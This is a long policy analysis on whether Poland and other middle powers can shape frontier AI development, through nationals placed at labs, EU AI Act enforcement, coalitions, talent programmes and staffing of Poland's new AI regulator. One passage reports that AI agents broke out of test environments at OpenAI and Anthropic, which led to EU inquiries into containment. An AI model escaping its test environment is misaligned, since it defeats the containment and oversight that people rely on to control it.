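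Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are right that access does not give a government control over how a lab trains its models, but a partnership would not either. Its members would decide how to train their own models, while OpenAI could carry on as before, perhaps more hurriedly because it had a new competitor. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not put safety first by default, and claim only that its members could choose to stay out of the race. A partnership could influence existing labs only indirectly, for instance by showing that a safer method works or by training people who later become regulators.

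### Where the same people should work

All these plans need the kind of expert that advocates of placement want to send abroad, so the two sides partly disagree about where the same people should work. A Polish researcher who knows how to test whether a model can attack computer networks might fix a flaw before release if she worked at OpenAI. But the company can dismiss her, as it did Korbak, and recruit a replacement from anywhere in the world. At the AI Office, her findings could support a legal order, and her successor would have the same powers. Her absence would also matter more there, because the Office has struggled to find senior staff.

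On the other hand, she would see only what the lab disclosed or the Office thought to demand, and her knowledge of how labs work would go out of date. A few years at a lab followed by a public post might be better than either alone. Governments would then need to offer jobs that people want to come back to, which is why CFG's proposal on pay matters.

Relying on EU law also gives influence to the EU as a whole rather than to Poland in particular. This is not a drawback for those who mainly want safer AI. But a government that wants something most other members oppose gains much less, because it has to win them over before the Commission's powers can help it.

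### If Washington or the labs resist

The EU's market power gives it influence only if it is willing to use that power. *Europe's regulatory double bind*, published in World Commerce Review, reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. The EU later postponed major parts of the AI Act. Public sources do not show how much of the delay was due to this pressure rather than practical difficulties.

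Supporters of EU law can reply that the delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for leading labs. That is a good point about the text of the law, but Axios found that the AI Office had not acted against any company by late August. Csernatoni (2025) argues in *The EU's AI Power Play* that rules need investment and European infrastructure behind them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of Europe's cloud market, which makes a confrontation with American companies riskier for the EU.

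Companies can also resist by making separate products for Europe, as some American firms did under earlier digital laws, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. They can also keep a model out of Europe altogether, though the usual reply is that a lab would lose too many customers by leaving. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which suggests that they prefer to stay.

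EU law is harder to enforce against developers that don't need European customers. CEPS gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model. CEPS suggests placing duties on the sites that distribute such models. This would slow their spread, but copies would still circulate elsewhere.

The reply about lost customers also assumes that labs make their money by selling one improved model after another. The 2022 post on AI trajectories describes a faster race, in which the first company to build transformative AI gains so much that it can give up the European market. If AI begins to speed up its own development in 2027, as Pachocki has warned it could, European sales may matter least to labs during the most dangerous period. A partnership with its own models would then give Europe something to fall back on, but it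 would have to start now, with a tenth of America's computing power.

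## The case that smaller powers cannot steer AI development at all

The plans described so far work only if a country without a leading AI lab can still change how such labs build AI, through their staff or the European market. Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the European market no longer provides that influence. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay from January 2026, he tells people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI to stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers from abroad.

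### Why pressure from outside fails

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable models, so safety advocates elsewhere tend to use their own governments to influence those two countries. They have promoted AI laws in the EU and Britain, asked ministers to press Washington and Beijing, and sought signatures for a treaty. Leicht argues that even if the EU's AI Act only sets conditions for selling in Europe, it effectively regulates development when a company must change how it develops models to keep a vital market, so his criticism extends to the Brussels effect.

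Leicht accepts that this kind of pressure once worked, but attributes its success to how few politicians were watching. Mid-level officials could agree on the substance of a law, and companies would start building the systems they needed to comply. By the time opponents organised, the law was hard to undo. He thinks the EU's privacy law may have succeeded this way, but each later law has met resistance sooner.

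Expert advice has lost influence for a similar reason. Leicht argues in an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, that politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI, so the people who explained it to them could also make recommendations. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates several times, and Leicht credits those meetings with leading to Britain's state AI institute and its 2023 summit on AI safety. Politicians now believe they understand AI, and their aides can find out in one search which side an expert took in an earlier fight over regulation.

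Washington has begun to defend its companies. European governments fear retaliation, so Leicht expects any lab that finds an EU rule too burdensome to escape it by enlisting the American government. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage Europeans to regulate American AI. He concedes that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are its soundest part, and calls the safety chapter of the Code of Practice "a very effective implementation tool". But he doubts anyone will enforce those rules once they hurt the labs, or that they add much to SB-53, California's law on frontier AI.

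Leicht also thinks that trying to steer AI development from smaller countries does damage. Advocates who ask Poland to use its limited goodwill in Washington to push for safer AI are asking it to make a sacrifice that mostly benefits other countries. Many advocates have also been reluctant to support European data centres and models, because Europe might become another competitor in a dangerous race. Ministers who want these will look for advice elsewhere. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports, and loud calls to constrain America from abroad make a treaty harder to get.

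Advocates can answer that human extinction would kill Poles too, so preventing it is in Poland's national interest. Leicht responds that nobody has had much success selling this argument to a government. He names no adviser who lost access and no American bill that failed because of advocacy abroad, so his claim about damage rests largely on his own reading of the politics. He does have relevant experience in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Anton Leicht*.

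### What Leicht wants experts to do instead

Leicht proposes that the same experts help their own countries cope with AI built elsewhere. One task is protecting against misuse, since rich countries with inattentive governments may be especially attractive targets for criminals. A frightened American government might regulate the models, but Leicht thinks a European one would have to pay for defences, some of which would also protect other countries. Europe is already rearming, so money for this may be easier to find.

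The economic danger is that AI moves income from local workers to American labs. The United States can tax those labs and compensate people who lose their jobs, but Poland mostly cannot. Leicht told Reed (2026) in a podcast interview that middle powers should make it easier for workers to change jobs. He described a hypothetical government that protects existing jobs and holds unemployment at 5% for a year or two, until uncompetitive firms collapse and unemployment jumps to 15%. Leicht and Ball (2026) say in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies.

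Leicht also wants safety experts to help write national AI strategies, even if this makes governments less interested in safety regulation. A country that handles AI badly could start a war while it briefly has a military advantage, or cut off chip supplies in desperation. He thinks better national planning would reduce both risks.

This advice would change what a group like AI Safety Poland does with its recruits. Leicht says many capable people want to help their home countries but end up in work focused on the United States, and he asks funders and training programmes to give them alternatives. A Canadian reader wrote in *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?* that the only visible path until then had been a highly competitive job at an American organisation. By Leicht's standard, CERT Polska's work repairing router software is a success whether or not it influences OpenAI.

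### The way back to influence

Leicht's one exception is that a group of middle powers might affect AI development again if it became strong in its own right. In June 2026, after an American export order had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best model, he estimated in *The Moonshot* that a coalition starting with the EU, Canada and Australia would need about $500 billion over four years to build a leading model. More than half would go on computing power, including some three million advanced chips that the US government could stop Nvidia from selling.

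The sum comes to $125 billion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of five American technology companies in 2026 at more than $700 billion, though not all of that is for AI. Leicht thinks the coalition could afford its project but that no treasury would agree to pay for it. He told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

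Nationals abroad would be essential to this project because they could come home. Leicht's plan calls for about seven founders from the participating countries, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff, most of them former employees of leading labs. They would bring unpublished methods with them, so he calls hiring them a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. He expects such hiring to become less useful as labs restrict what each employee knows.

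A cheaper option is to attract part of an existing lab. Moving a whole lab is unrealistic because labs depend on American computing power and investors, as Leicht explains in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* reaches the same conclusion. But a country that hosts a lab's data centres could shut them down if the lab broke a promise of access. Leicht says such a country still could not impose its will on how AI develops, although any leverage helps.

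### How far the argument reaches people inside labs

Leicht's January essay is about laws, treaties and diplomatic pressure. He does not argue in it that a lab's foreign employees are powerless. A Polish researcher can persuade a colleague at OpenAI to run another safety test without a vote in Warsaw or a foreign rule that Washington could retaliate against. Such a decision also gets little public attention, and Leicht thinks outside regulation used to work when it got little attention too. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about EU law and still advise Poles to join OpenAI.

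His point about scarce people does apply here. A researcher in San Francisco is unavailable to a ministry in Warsaw, so to justify the placement they have to achieve more there than they could at home. His point about attention also applies if a government runs the placements and boasts about them, because doing so turns a private career into a foreign attempt to influence an American company.

The argument applies much more directly to jobs in the AI Office. If the Commission will not enforce its rules against Washington's wishes, even an excellent Polish official there will achieve little. Leicht accepts that people can shape EU law, and says safety advocates played a substantial role in passing the AI Act, but he doubts that the law can still change what American labs do. An official who works on cybersecurity or on how European companies use AI would be doing roughly what he recommends.

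### Replies from defenders of EU rules

Defenders of the AI Act point out that it has already adapted to new technology. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) describes how EU governments and the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had covered only particular uses. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, helped shape those rules, so he is partly defending his own work. By his count, the AI Office has more than 125 staff, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

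This history also complicates Leicht's account of attention. Parliament proposed its rules for these models in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI impossible for politicians to ignore. Leicht could reply that the negotiators did not yet face an American administration ready to retaliate. That would make Washington's attitude more important than public attention.

When the Code of Practice appeared, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would shift labs towards safer practices. OpenAI's return to assessing harmful manipulation is a small example of that shift. It also shows something the EU rules add to SB-53. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) says the drafting process gives other governments a model for writing AI rules democratically, whatever the labs do.

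None of this answers Leicht's doubt about enforcement, and Uuk agrees that enforcement is the real test. That test has begun with the Commission's response to AI agents that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, but that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. In early December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations within weeks, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

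Leicht predicts that enforcement will fail when it becomes burdensome, so merely opening an investigation would not refute him. An order to change how a lab tests its models, upheld over American objections, would be strong evidence against his prediction. It would support his prediction if the Commission dropped the matter under threat of tariffs.

Events have also weakened Leicht's assumption that labs can count on Washington for help against the EU. About five weeks after his January essay, the Pentagon said it would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models. In March, Leicht wrote that the government was trying to derail, if not destroy, the company. A lab in that position may get little help from Washington, though OpenAI might still get plenty.

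### Replies from defenders of coalitions

Other critics think Leicht underestimates what middle powers could do together. The research group Forethought argues that the United States needs its allies' chips, equipment and military support to stay ahead of China. Allies could demand access to American models in return, and threaten to supply China if Washington refused. They could also ask for slower development, or for military AI designed to refuse orders to attack them. A government could make these demands about how AI is built purely out of self-interest, so Leicht's complaint about sacrificing the nation for a global cause would not apply.

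However, the threat may not be credible. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, but guywj writes in *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, that this gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls. The United States could respond through trade, finance or security. guywj suggests pooling Dutch machines, Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment and Canadian energy, so that Washington would face several suppliers at once. The coalition might still fall apart, but trying it would cost far less than $500 billion, and Leicht's larger project could later use the same alliance. The coalition's immediate aim is access to American models, so its success would not give members a say in how labs train them.

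The most ambitious proposal, in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, is a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members. Penalties would rise to complete economic isolation, and members could claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. The treaty would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have less than half the required population, so the treaty would also need India or several other large countries. Leicht praises the proposal's honesty about what success would take, but thinks governments would have strong reasons to defect and no safe way to back out.

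CERRE recommends a milder approach in which the EU keeps its regulation, uses competition law to spread power among more companies, and agrees on common priorities with middle powers. This would help most if advanced AI became a cheap commodity, because each lab would then matter less.

The most practical reply is that governments can do some of both. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends work that reduces AI risks while serving goals a government already has, such as preparing for cyberattacks and testing new models. Meanwhile, experts could draft stricter rules for a time when politicians want them. Leicht would object that campaigning for those rules damages an expert's standing on everything else. That warning is reasonable for campaigners but applies less to a state AI institute, which can test models for national security reasons and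 still get labs to fix the problems it finds.

### Where the three positions disagree

Those who favour placement, those who rely on EU law and state expertise, and Leicht disagree on six factual questions. Each question bears on at least one of the five claims made for placement.

1. How many nationals hold influential posts, and what would it cost to add more? This concerns the first claim, that enough people reach posts that matter. Placement needs additions to be cheap. Its rivals need the same people to achieve more in public bodies, which for Leicht means mostly bodies at home.
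2. Can staff change a lab's decisions? The second claim says they can, and placement in labs fails without it. Supporters of EU law need commercial pressure to outweigh staff in most cases. Leicht's case against outside pressure survives either answer, but his advice to work at home looks worse if staff have much power.
3. Can the host state shut foreigners out? The fourth claim is that nobody stops them, so placement needs Washington to leave them in their jobs. Those who rely on EU law can accept their removal, provided Washington cannot also block European enforcement. Leicht expects that it can.
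4. Do labs favour the countries their researchers come from? A government seeking national advantage needs them to do so, and to give more than the country would have received anyway, which involves the third and fifth claims. Advocates of safer AI for everyone do not need any favouritism. The other two positions need it to be small compared with what a large market or a capable cyber agency can obtain.
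5. Do EU officials favour their home countries? This tests the third claim, about what people in these posts want. Placement for national advantage needs them at least to share early warnings and local knowledge. Reliance on EU law works better if they are impartial, and Leicht's argument does not depend on the answer.
6. What actually changes EU law? Placement needs individuals to have altered the text in ways that votes and lobbying would not have, as the second and fifth claims require. Supporters of EU law need governments and Parliament to be able to hold out against the companies. Leicht can grant that individuals shaped the AI Act in 2023, but he needs Washington and the labs to prevail now whenever a rule becomes expensive.

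## How many nationals hold such posts, and what it costs to add more

Leading AI labs do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so nobody can directly count a country's nationals there. Analysts instead look up the degrees and employers of people who write AI papers. Much of this work uses papers from NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference.

### Where AI researchers train and work

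*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers whose papers NeurIPS accepted in 2022 and updates a study of the 2019 conference. In early 2026 The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors in total, from the December 2025 conference. The studies use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

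Half the researchers in the 2025 sample had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, while the American share fell from 20% to 12%. American institutions employed 59% of the researchers in 2019, 42% in 2022 and 32% in 2025, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28% to 37%. According to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), Europe produced 17% of the 2019 researchers but employed only 10%, so it was losing talent well before ChatGPT.

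These figures are least reliable for researchers at leading labs, who matter most here. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work at secretive labs. A senior researcher at OpenAI may therefore be missing from the data.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a broader count by the data firm Zeki, which identifies people through their research, data repositories and new models but does not cover China. Britain is ahead of Germany at the conference but well behind it in Zeki's count, so even the ranking of large countries depends on the measure.

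| Country of work | Lead authors at NeurIPS 2025 (The Economist) | AI authors and inventors, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | The same per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,152 | not covered | not covered |
| United States | 1,810 | 220,520 | 64.8 |
| Britain | 230 | 34,370 | 49.6 |
| Germany | 210 | 48,520 | 58.1 |
| France | 103 | 18,820 | 27.5 |
| Poland | 11 | not shown | not shown |

Poland's 11 lead authors are about 0.2% of the conference total. Germany has a little over twice Poland's population and had 19 times as many lead authors. The count is by workplace, so it doesn't measure how many researchers Poland trained and then lost. Poland's number could be low because good researchers leave, or because Polish universities do little research of the kind NeurIPS accepts.

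Net arrivals of researchers in the United States fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's twelve-month rolling average. By the same measure, Britain gained about 5 in 2025, France had no net change and Germany lost about 2. A country that began sending people to American labs today would be working against the American trend.

### Ten Poles out of fifty

The claim that 10 of OpenAI's first 50 employees were Polish comes from the recollection of Szymon Sidor, a research scientist at OpenAI, who spoke publicly at the University of Warsaw with Sam Altman and Wojciech Zaremba on 23 May 2023. According to The Recursive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023), Sidor said that about 10 of the company's roughly 50 employees were Polish in its early stages. Those employees may not have been the first 50 OpenAI hired, and Sidor did not explain whom he counted as Polish.

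The organiser of the Warsaw recruitment project made a stronger claim when he sought money on Manifund, a site where donors fund small charitable projects. He cited The Recursive's article for the 10 in 50, but added that most of the ten came from the University of Warsaw, and his title credited the university with training "close to 20%" of early employees. The article contains nothing about where they studied, and most of ten could be as few as six, or 12% of the staff. Sidor is presumably one of the ten, and IDEAS NCBR (2023), the research centre that hosted the talk, describes him as a graduate of Cambridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

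Sidor was there, though, and has no obvious reason to be far wrong. If he was right, 20% of OpenAI's staff came from a country with about 0.5% of the world's population, which is 40 times its proportional share.

That number is calculated correctly, but it is a poor measure of Polish talent. Most of the world's people never had a chance to study computer science at a good university, so almost any European country would look strong by this comparison. The ten also probably didn't reach OpenAI independently of one another, because Zaremba was a co-founder, and founders tend to hire people they know or people their friends recommend. Finally, we are looking at Poland and OpenAI because the number is striking, and with nearly 200 countries and several labs, some country was likely to be heavily over-represented at one of them.

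The same ten people would make up 0.2% of OpenAI's current staff of about 4,500, less than half of Poland's share of the world's population. Poland would need about 22 people there to match that share, and 900 to keep the 20% Sidor remembered. There is no public count of how many Poles OpenAI employs now.

The smaller group of people who worked on a leading model may be more relevant. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-5, including some in marketing and design, and found that 15%, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Ten Poles would be 2% of the same group.

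### Why seniority matters more than numbers

Having many nationals at an AI lab does not by itself give a country influence there. If it did, China would have far more influence at OpenAI than Poland does, yet nobody seriously suggests that Beijing steers the company through its Chinese-trained engineers. American companies have particular reasons to be wary of China, but friendly countries cannot rely on numbers either. The consultancy BCG estimates that foreigners hold nearly 40% of AI jobs at top American technology firms, so a few dozen more from any one country would not stand out.

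One person in a senior post may have more influence over a lab than many engineers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's Polish chief scientist, has a large say in what its researchers work on. Twenty more Polish engineers would raise Poland's share of the staff by less than half a percentage point, and most would work on problems someone else had chosen.

It is hard for a government to get its nationals into senior posts. Zaremba is senior at OpenAI partly because he helped found it in 2015, which no careers programme could have arranged. Altman told the Warsaw audience that he didn't know what Poland did to create such talent. A government can fund mathematics teaching in the hope of producing another researcher like Pachocki, but it may have to wait twenty years and cannot choose where the graduates go.

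A country with only a few nationals in senior posts can also lose them quickly. In its October 2026 article on Tomek Korbak's dismissal, Rzeczpospolita named five Poles who had worked at OpenAI. Three had left within the year. Korbak had lost his job, Jerry Tworek had gone to found a start-up called Core Automation, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran robotics and consumer hardware, had left over a contract with the Pentagon. Only Pachocki and Zaremba remained, and Zaremba had been head of AI resilience since March.

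The list also shows how loosely the press uses the word "Polish". The article calls all five compatriots without explaining why any of them qualifies. Pachocki and Zaremba took first degrees in Warsaw. The article mentions neither citizenship nor schooling for Kalinowski, who may be included only because of her surname. A count by first degree, as in the NeurIPS studies, would include Pachocki and Zaremba but probably record Sidor as British. A count by workplace would classify all five as American. To assess influence, we would want to know who still has working ties to Poland, which none of these methods measures.

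### A recruitment drive in Warsaw

The early Poles reached OpenAI without anyone in Warsaw planning it. One small project has since tried to recruit people deliberately, and its organiser, Piotr Zaborszczyk, has been frank about how it went.

Zaborszczyk had studied computer science at the University of Warsaw, and he wanted to introduce students on the same course to AI safety and prepare the best of them for international programmes. He told donors on Manifund that about $5,000 would cover the first semester. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, later added a small sum for two hackathons, saying he had met a surprising number of Warsaw graduates in elite technical circles.

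Recruiting in person brought in almost nobody. Zaborszczyk spent 15 hours at AI meetups and found nobody who wanted to join a group on extinction risk, and printed leaflets did not help. In October 2025 he helped organise a panel discussion at the university, with food and posters paid for by the grant. Thirty people came, and one became an active member of his online groups.

He had more success online. Over more than 200 hours he sent over 20,000 messages to members of Facebook groups about AI and student life, and 160 people joined a group chat, about one for every 125 messages. He spent another 200 hours keeping the conversation going for five months. He then decided that most members only wanted to read, and started again on a different platform, where his new server had 80 members when he reported. He also brought about 50 people into AI Safety Poland's online community.

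Zaborszczyk estimates that he spent more than 500 hours on the work, living partly on rent from flats he owns. He does not report that any recruit went on to a training programme or a job. He had wanted to find the university's strongest engineers but reached a somewhat different group, because the server mainly hosts non-technical discussion in Polish.

The Warsaw project is one man's experience, and cold messages from a stranger may be a bad way to reach talented students anywhere. But it shows that a famous alumnus at OpenAI doesn't make a university easy to recruit from. AI Safety Poland organised meetups in four cities in early 2026, with help from local partners and a $4,800 grant meant to cover most of the cost of five events. Making contacts is cheap, but the cost per person who changes career as a result may be very high.

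### What larger programmes publish

The bigger international programmes report much better results. MATS, which pairs promising researchers with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks, had taken 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 round. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel.

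BlueDot Impact runs short online courses for far more people. It advertises that it has more than 10,000 alumni and that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Together, these figures would imply about 2,500 people in such roles. Yet BlueDot says on the same page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. It is impossible to tell whether BlueDot trained a large part of the field, defines an impactful role generously, or bases the one-quarter figure on only some of its courses.

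The 58 of Talos Network's 83 alumni who have relevant jobs are the closest match for what a European government might want. Talos is also the easiest of the three to cost. It asks donors for €20,000 to fund a six-month junior placement, or €50,000 for a year-long senior one. Its 2026 budget is €2.5 million and its main fellowship takes about 50 people a year, so it spends roughly €50,000 per fellow. If 70% of fellows find relevant work, as in the past, the cost is about €71,000 for each one who does. This estimate is a little too high, because some of the budget pays for alumni events and a new course for senior professionals.

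None of these headline figures separates graduates by nationality. They also count jobs of very different importance, and a job in the field may not serve the purpose of the training. A 2024 survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found three alumni who described themselves as working on AI capabilities, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the main stage of building a model. A government that wants a contact close to a lab's most important technical work would welcome those jobs, even though someone who supports MATS in order to slow dangerous AI might see them as a failure.

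### Who would have gone anyway

A high placement rate does not show that a programme made much difference, because good programmes choose people who were likely to succeed anyway. For example, about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 round, so the people it accepted had already beaten 94% of applicants on research skill and technical ability.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 programmes, including MATS, Talos and BlueDot. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on asking participants. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, estimates that such programmes have received at least $70 million.

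Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got the job without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good. If either condition fails, the programme "has moved a person around rather than adding one". Only the first condition matters to a government seeking national advantage.

The available evidence on the first condition is discouraging. In a MATS alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen would probably have found another way into the field. MATS (2026), analysing 123 voluntary replies to a later survey, treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to answer. Better research skills were the most common single benefit, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference together had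 75. Those three help a person win a job, but often at the expense of another good applicant.

Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster. In an earlier MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Kidd also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who said that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS. If AI is moving as fast as Pachocki thinks, half a year could matter a lot, and one new organisation could justify supporting many fellows who would have managed without the programme.

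Someone who runs selection for ML4Good, a similar programme, argued that such courses exist largely for their best two or three participants, who may achieve more than all the rest. Thomas-Walters replied that these participants are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. Both could be right, and neither has the data to settle the question.

Oversubscribed programmes could estimate fairly cheaply how many of their participants would have entered AI safety anyway. They already have scores for the applicants they narrowly rejected, and Thomas-Walters suggests checking what those people are doing eighteen months later. If half of them also work in AI safety, the programme deserves much less credit than its placement rate suggests. This comparison would be of little use for judging the effect on the strongest participants, and most programmes are too small to get a clear answer without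 pooling their results. ML4Good has said it aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

Until then, the cost of adding one person is mostly guesswork. If 35 of Talos's 50 fellows find relevant jobs in a year, and half of those 35 would not have done so without the programme, each additional person costs about €140,000. If the programme made the difference for only one in five of them, the cost is about €360,000. Either sum is small for a government, but the person it adds to the field is usually junior. If one graduate in 40 went on to a highly significant role, each person in such a role would cost about €2 million, or more if some of them would have got there anyway.

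Junior AI safety researchers are also becoming less scarce. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, while the field remains short of experienced mentors and managers. A Polish programme modelled on MATS would add a few junior researchers when there are already plenty. Helping a few experienced engineers move into the field looks like a better use of the money, although Talos admits that its own programme for them is untested.

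### What emigration costs the home country

When a country sends people abroad, it loses the work of people it paid to educate. Economists call this loss brain drain, and programme budgets leave it out. It may be temporary if the people return with better skills, or if they stay in touch and pass on what they learn.

The best evidence on whether researchers return home is about China. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers from the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had first degrees from China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One might have expected more to leave, because American officials treated many Chinese researchers with suspicion during those years.

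The Economist measured something slightly different and found more movement. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 28% were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. The two results are compatible because established researchers mostly stay where they are, while recent graduates have become more willing to go home.

The few who return can matter a great deal. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, as Pachocki did, and started Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and American start-ups now build products on its Kimi models, which anyone can download.

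Expecting the same of Poland would be rash, and there seems to be no comparable study of Polish researchers. Chinese returnees can join companies near the front of the field, and a state scheme, the Qiming Plan, offers them salaries above $100,000, research grants and help with housing. Poland has no such company. A Polish researcher who came home from OpenAI would probably have to stop working on the most advanced models, or start a company and raise the money for it.

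China's record also suggests that emigrants are not essential. In 2019 about a third of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China, and by 2025 the share was 68%. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that startled American labs in January 2025, had a foreign degree. China could keep its researchers because it had enough good universities and employers. For a country of 37 million, letting some of its best researchers learn abroad may still be the only way to gain such expertise.

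### Staffing Poland's AI regulator

Poland now needs AI specialists for its own government. The law of 3 July 2026 created its planned AI regulator, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI, from its Polish initials). Most EU members divide AI regulation among existing bodies. Jan Króliński, who wrote interface's study of the regulator, explains in *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (2026) that the Polish government chose a single new body because it thought the country had too few AI specialists for every agency to build its own team. It expected the agencies to compete with each other for the same people.

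The digital ministry first planned for 100 staff by 2027, but the cheaper draft of February 2026 allowed for 70, in a unit inside the ministry. According to interface, the government's impact assessment listed the shortage of people who understand AI, law and cybersecurity as a main risk. The compromise cut the money for dealing with that shortage. The ministry was arguing for a larger budget at the time, so it had a reason to stress the shortage.

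Seventy posts is still a respectable number, given that Spain's AI agency had about 30 staff in mid-2025 and the EU's AI Office has just over 125 for the whole single market. Poland is more likely to have trouble finding people than to have too few posts for them. Public sources do not yet show how many of the 70 posts the ministry has filled.

On 11 September, three days before nominations closed, the only candidate to head KRiBSI was Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director in the digital ministry, according to Łozińska's *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (2026). Parliament appointed her a week later, Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reported. The lack of competition may reflect politics more than the supply of experts, since outsiders seldom compete for a post that a parliamentary majority will fill. By early November KRiBSI had held its first sitting, opened its online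 services and begun recruiting for its advisory council, whose members would be unpaid under the draft law.

At her hearing in September, Krzypkowska said the first inspections would cover systems that assess employees' emotions and apps that create fake nude images, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). She also wants to give small firms technical help in testing their products. This work calls for competent engineers who understand the law. Someone who designs new training methods at OpenAI would probably be wasted on it and would not take the pay. The draft budget, including all other running costs, came to about €89,000 a year for each of the 70 posts.

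So Pachocki's absence does the regulator very little harm. A programme that sends young Polish engineers to Brussels or London could harm it more, because it might otherwise hire them. Ten of them would fill a seventh of KRiBSI's planned posts, but would make up only one in 450 of OpenAI's employees. At KRiBSI they would have legal powers over AI products on the Polish market, though not over how OpenAI trains its models.

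## What employees can change inside a leading AI lab

Ten Polish engineers at OpenAI would have only the influence that employees can win for themselves, without the legal authority they would have at KRiBSI. Employees of AI companies have sometimes forced large changes, but usually when hundreds acted together, and the changes did not always make AI safer.

### Where staff get their power

Few people know how to train a leading model, and rival labs compete for them. A company that loses a research team may lose months of work, so a threat to leave can influence its decisions even if nobody leaves. The threat is strongest when many people make it at once and another employer is ready to hire them.

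Researchers also make decisions that no manager can check in detail. Whoever designs a safety test largely decides what counts as passing it. And a lab needs the trust of customers, recruits and politicians, so public complaints from its own staff can seriously harm it.

A single researcher is much easier to ignore than a group. OpenAI can replace almost any employee. Employees who go public risk breaking confidentiality agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused anyway, journalists obtained the documents, and the company soon dropped the terms. Governments can also limit what foreign staff may work on.

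Competition limits what even lab leaders can do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a game where each gains by acting selfishly, though all would be better off if none did.

### Google and Project Maven

The best-known staff victory came at Google in 2018. The company was supplying image-recognition software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and many employees learned of it only when the press reported it that March. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Pichai then published a set of AI principles that ruled out building weapons.

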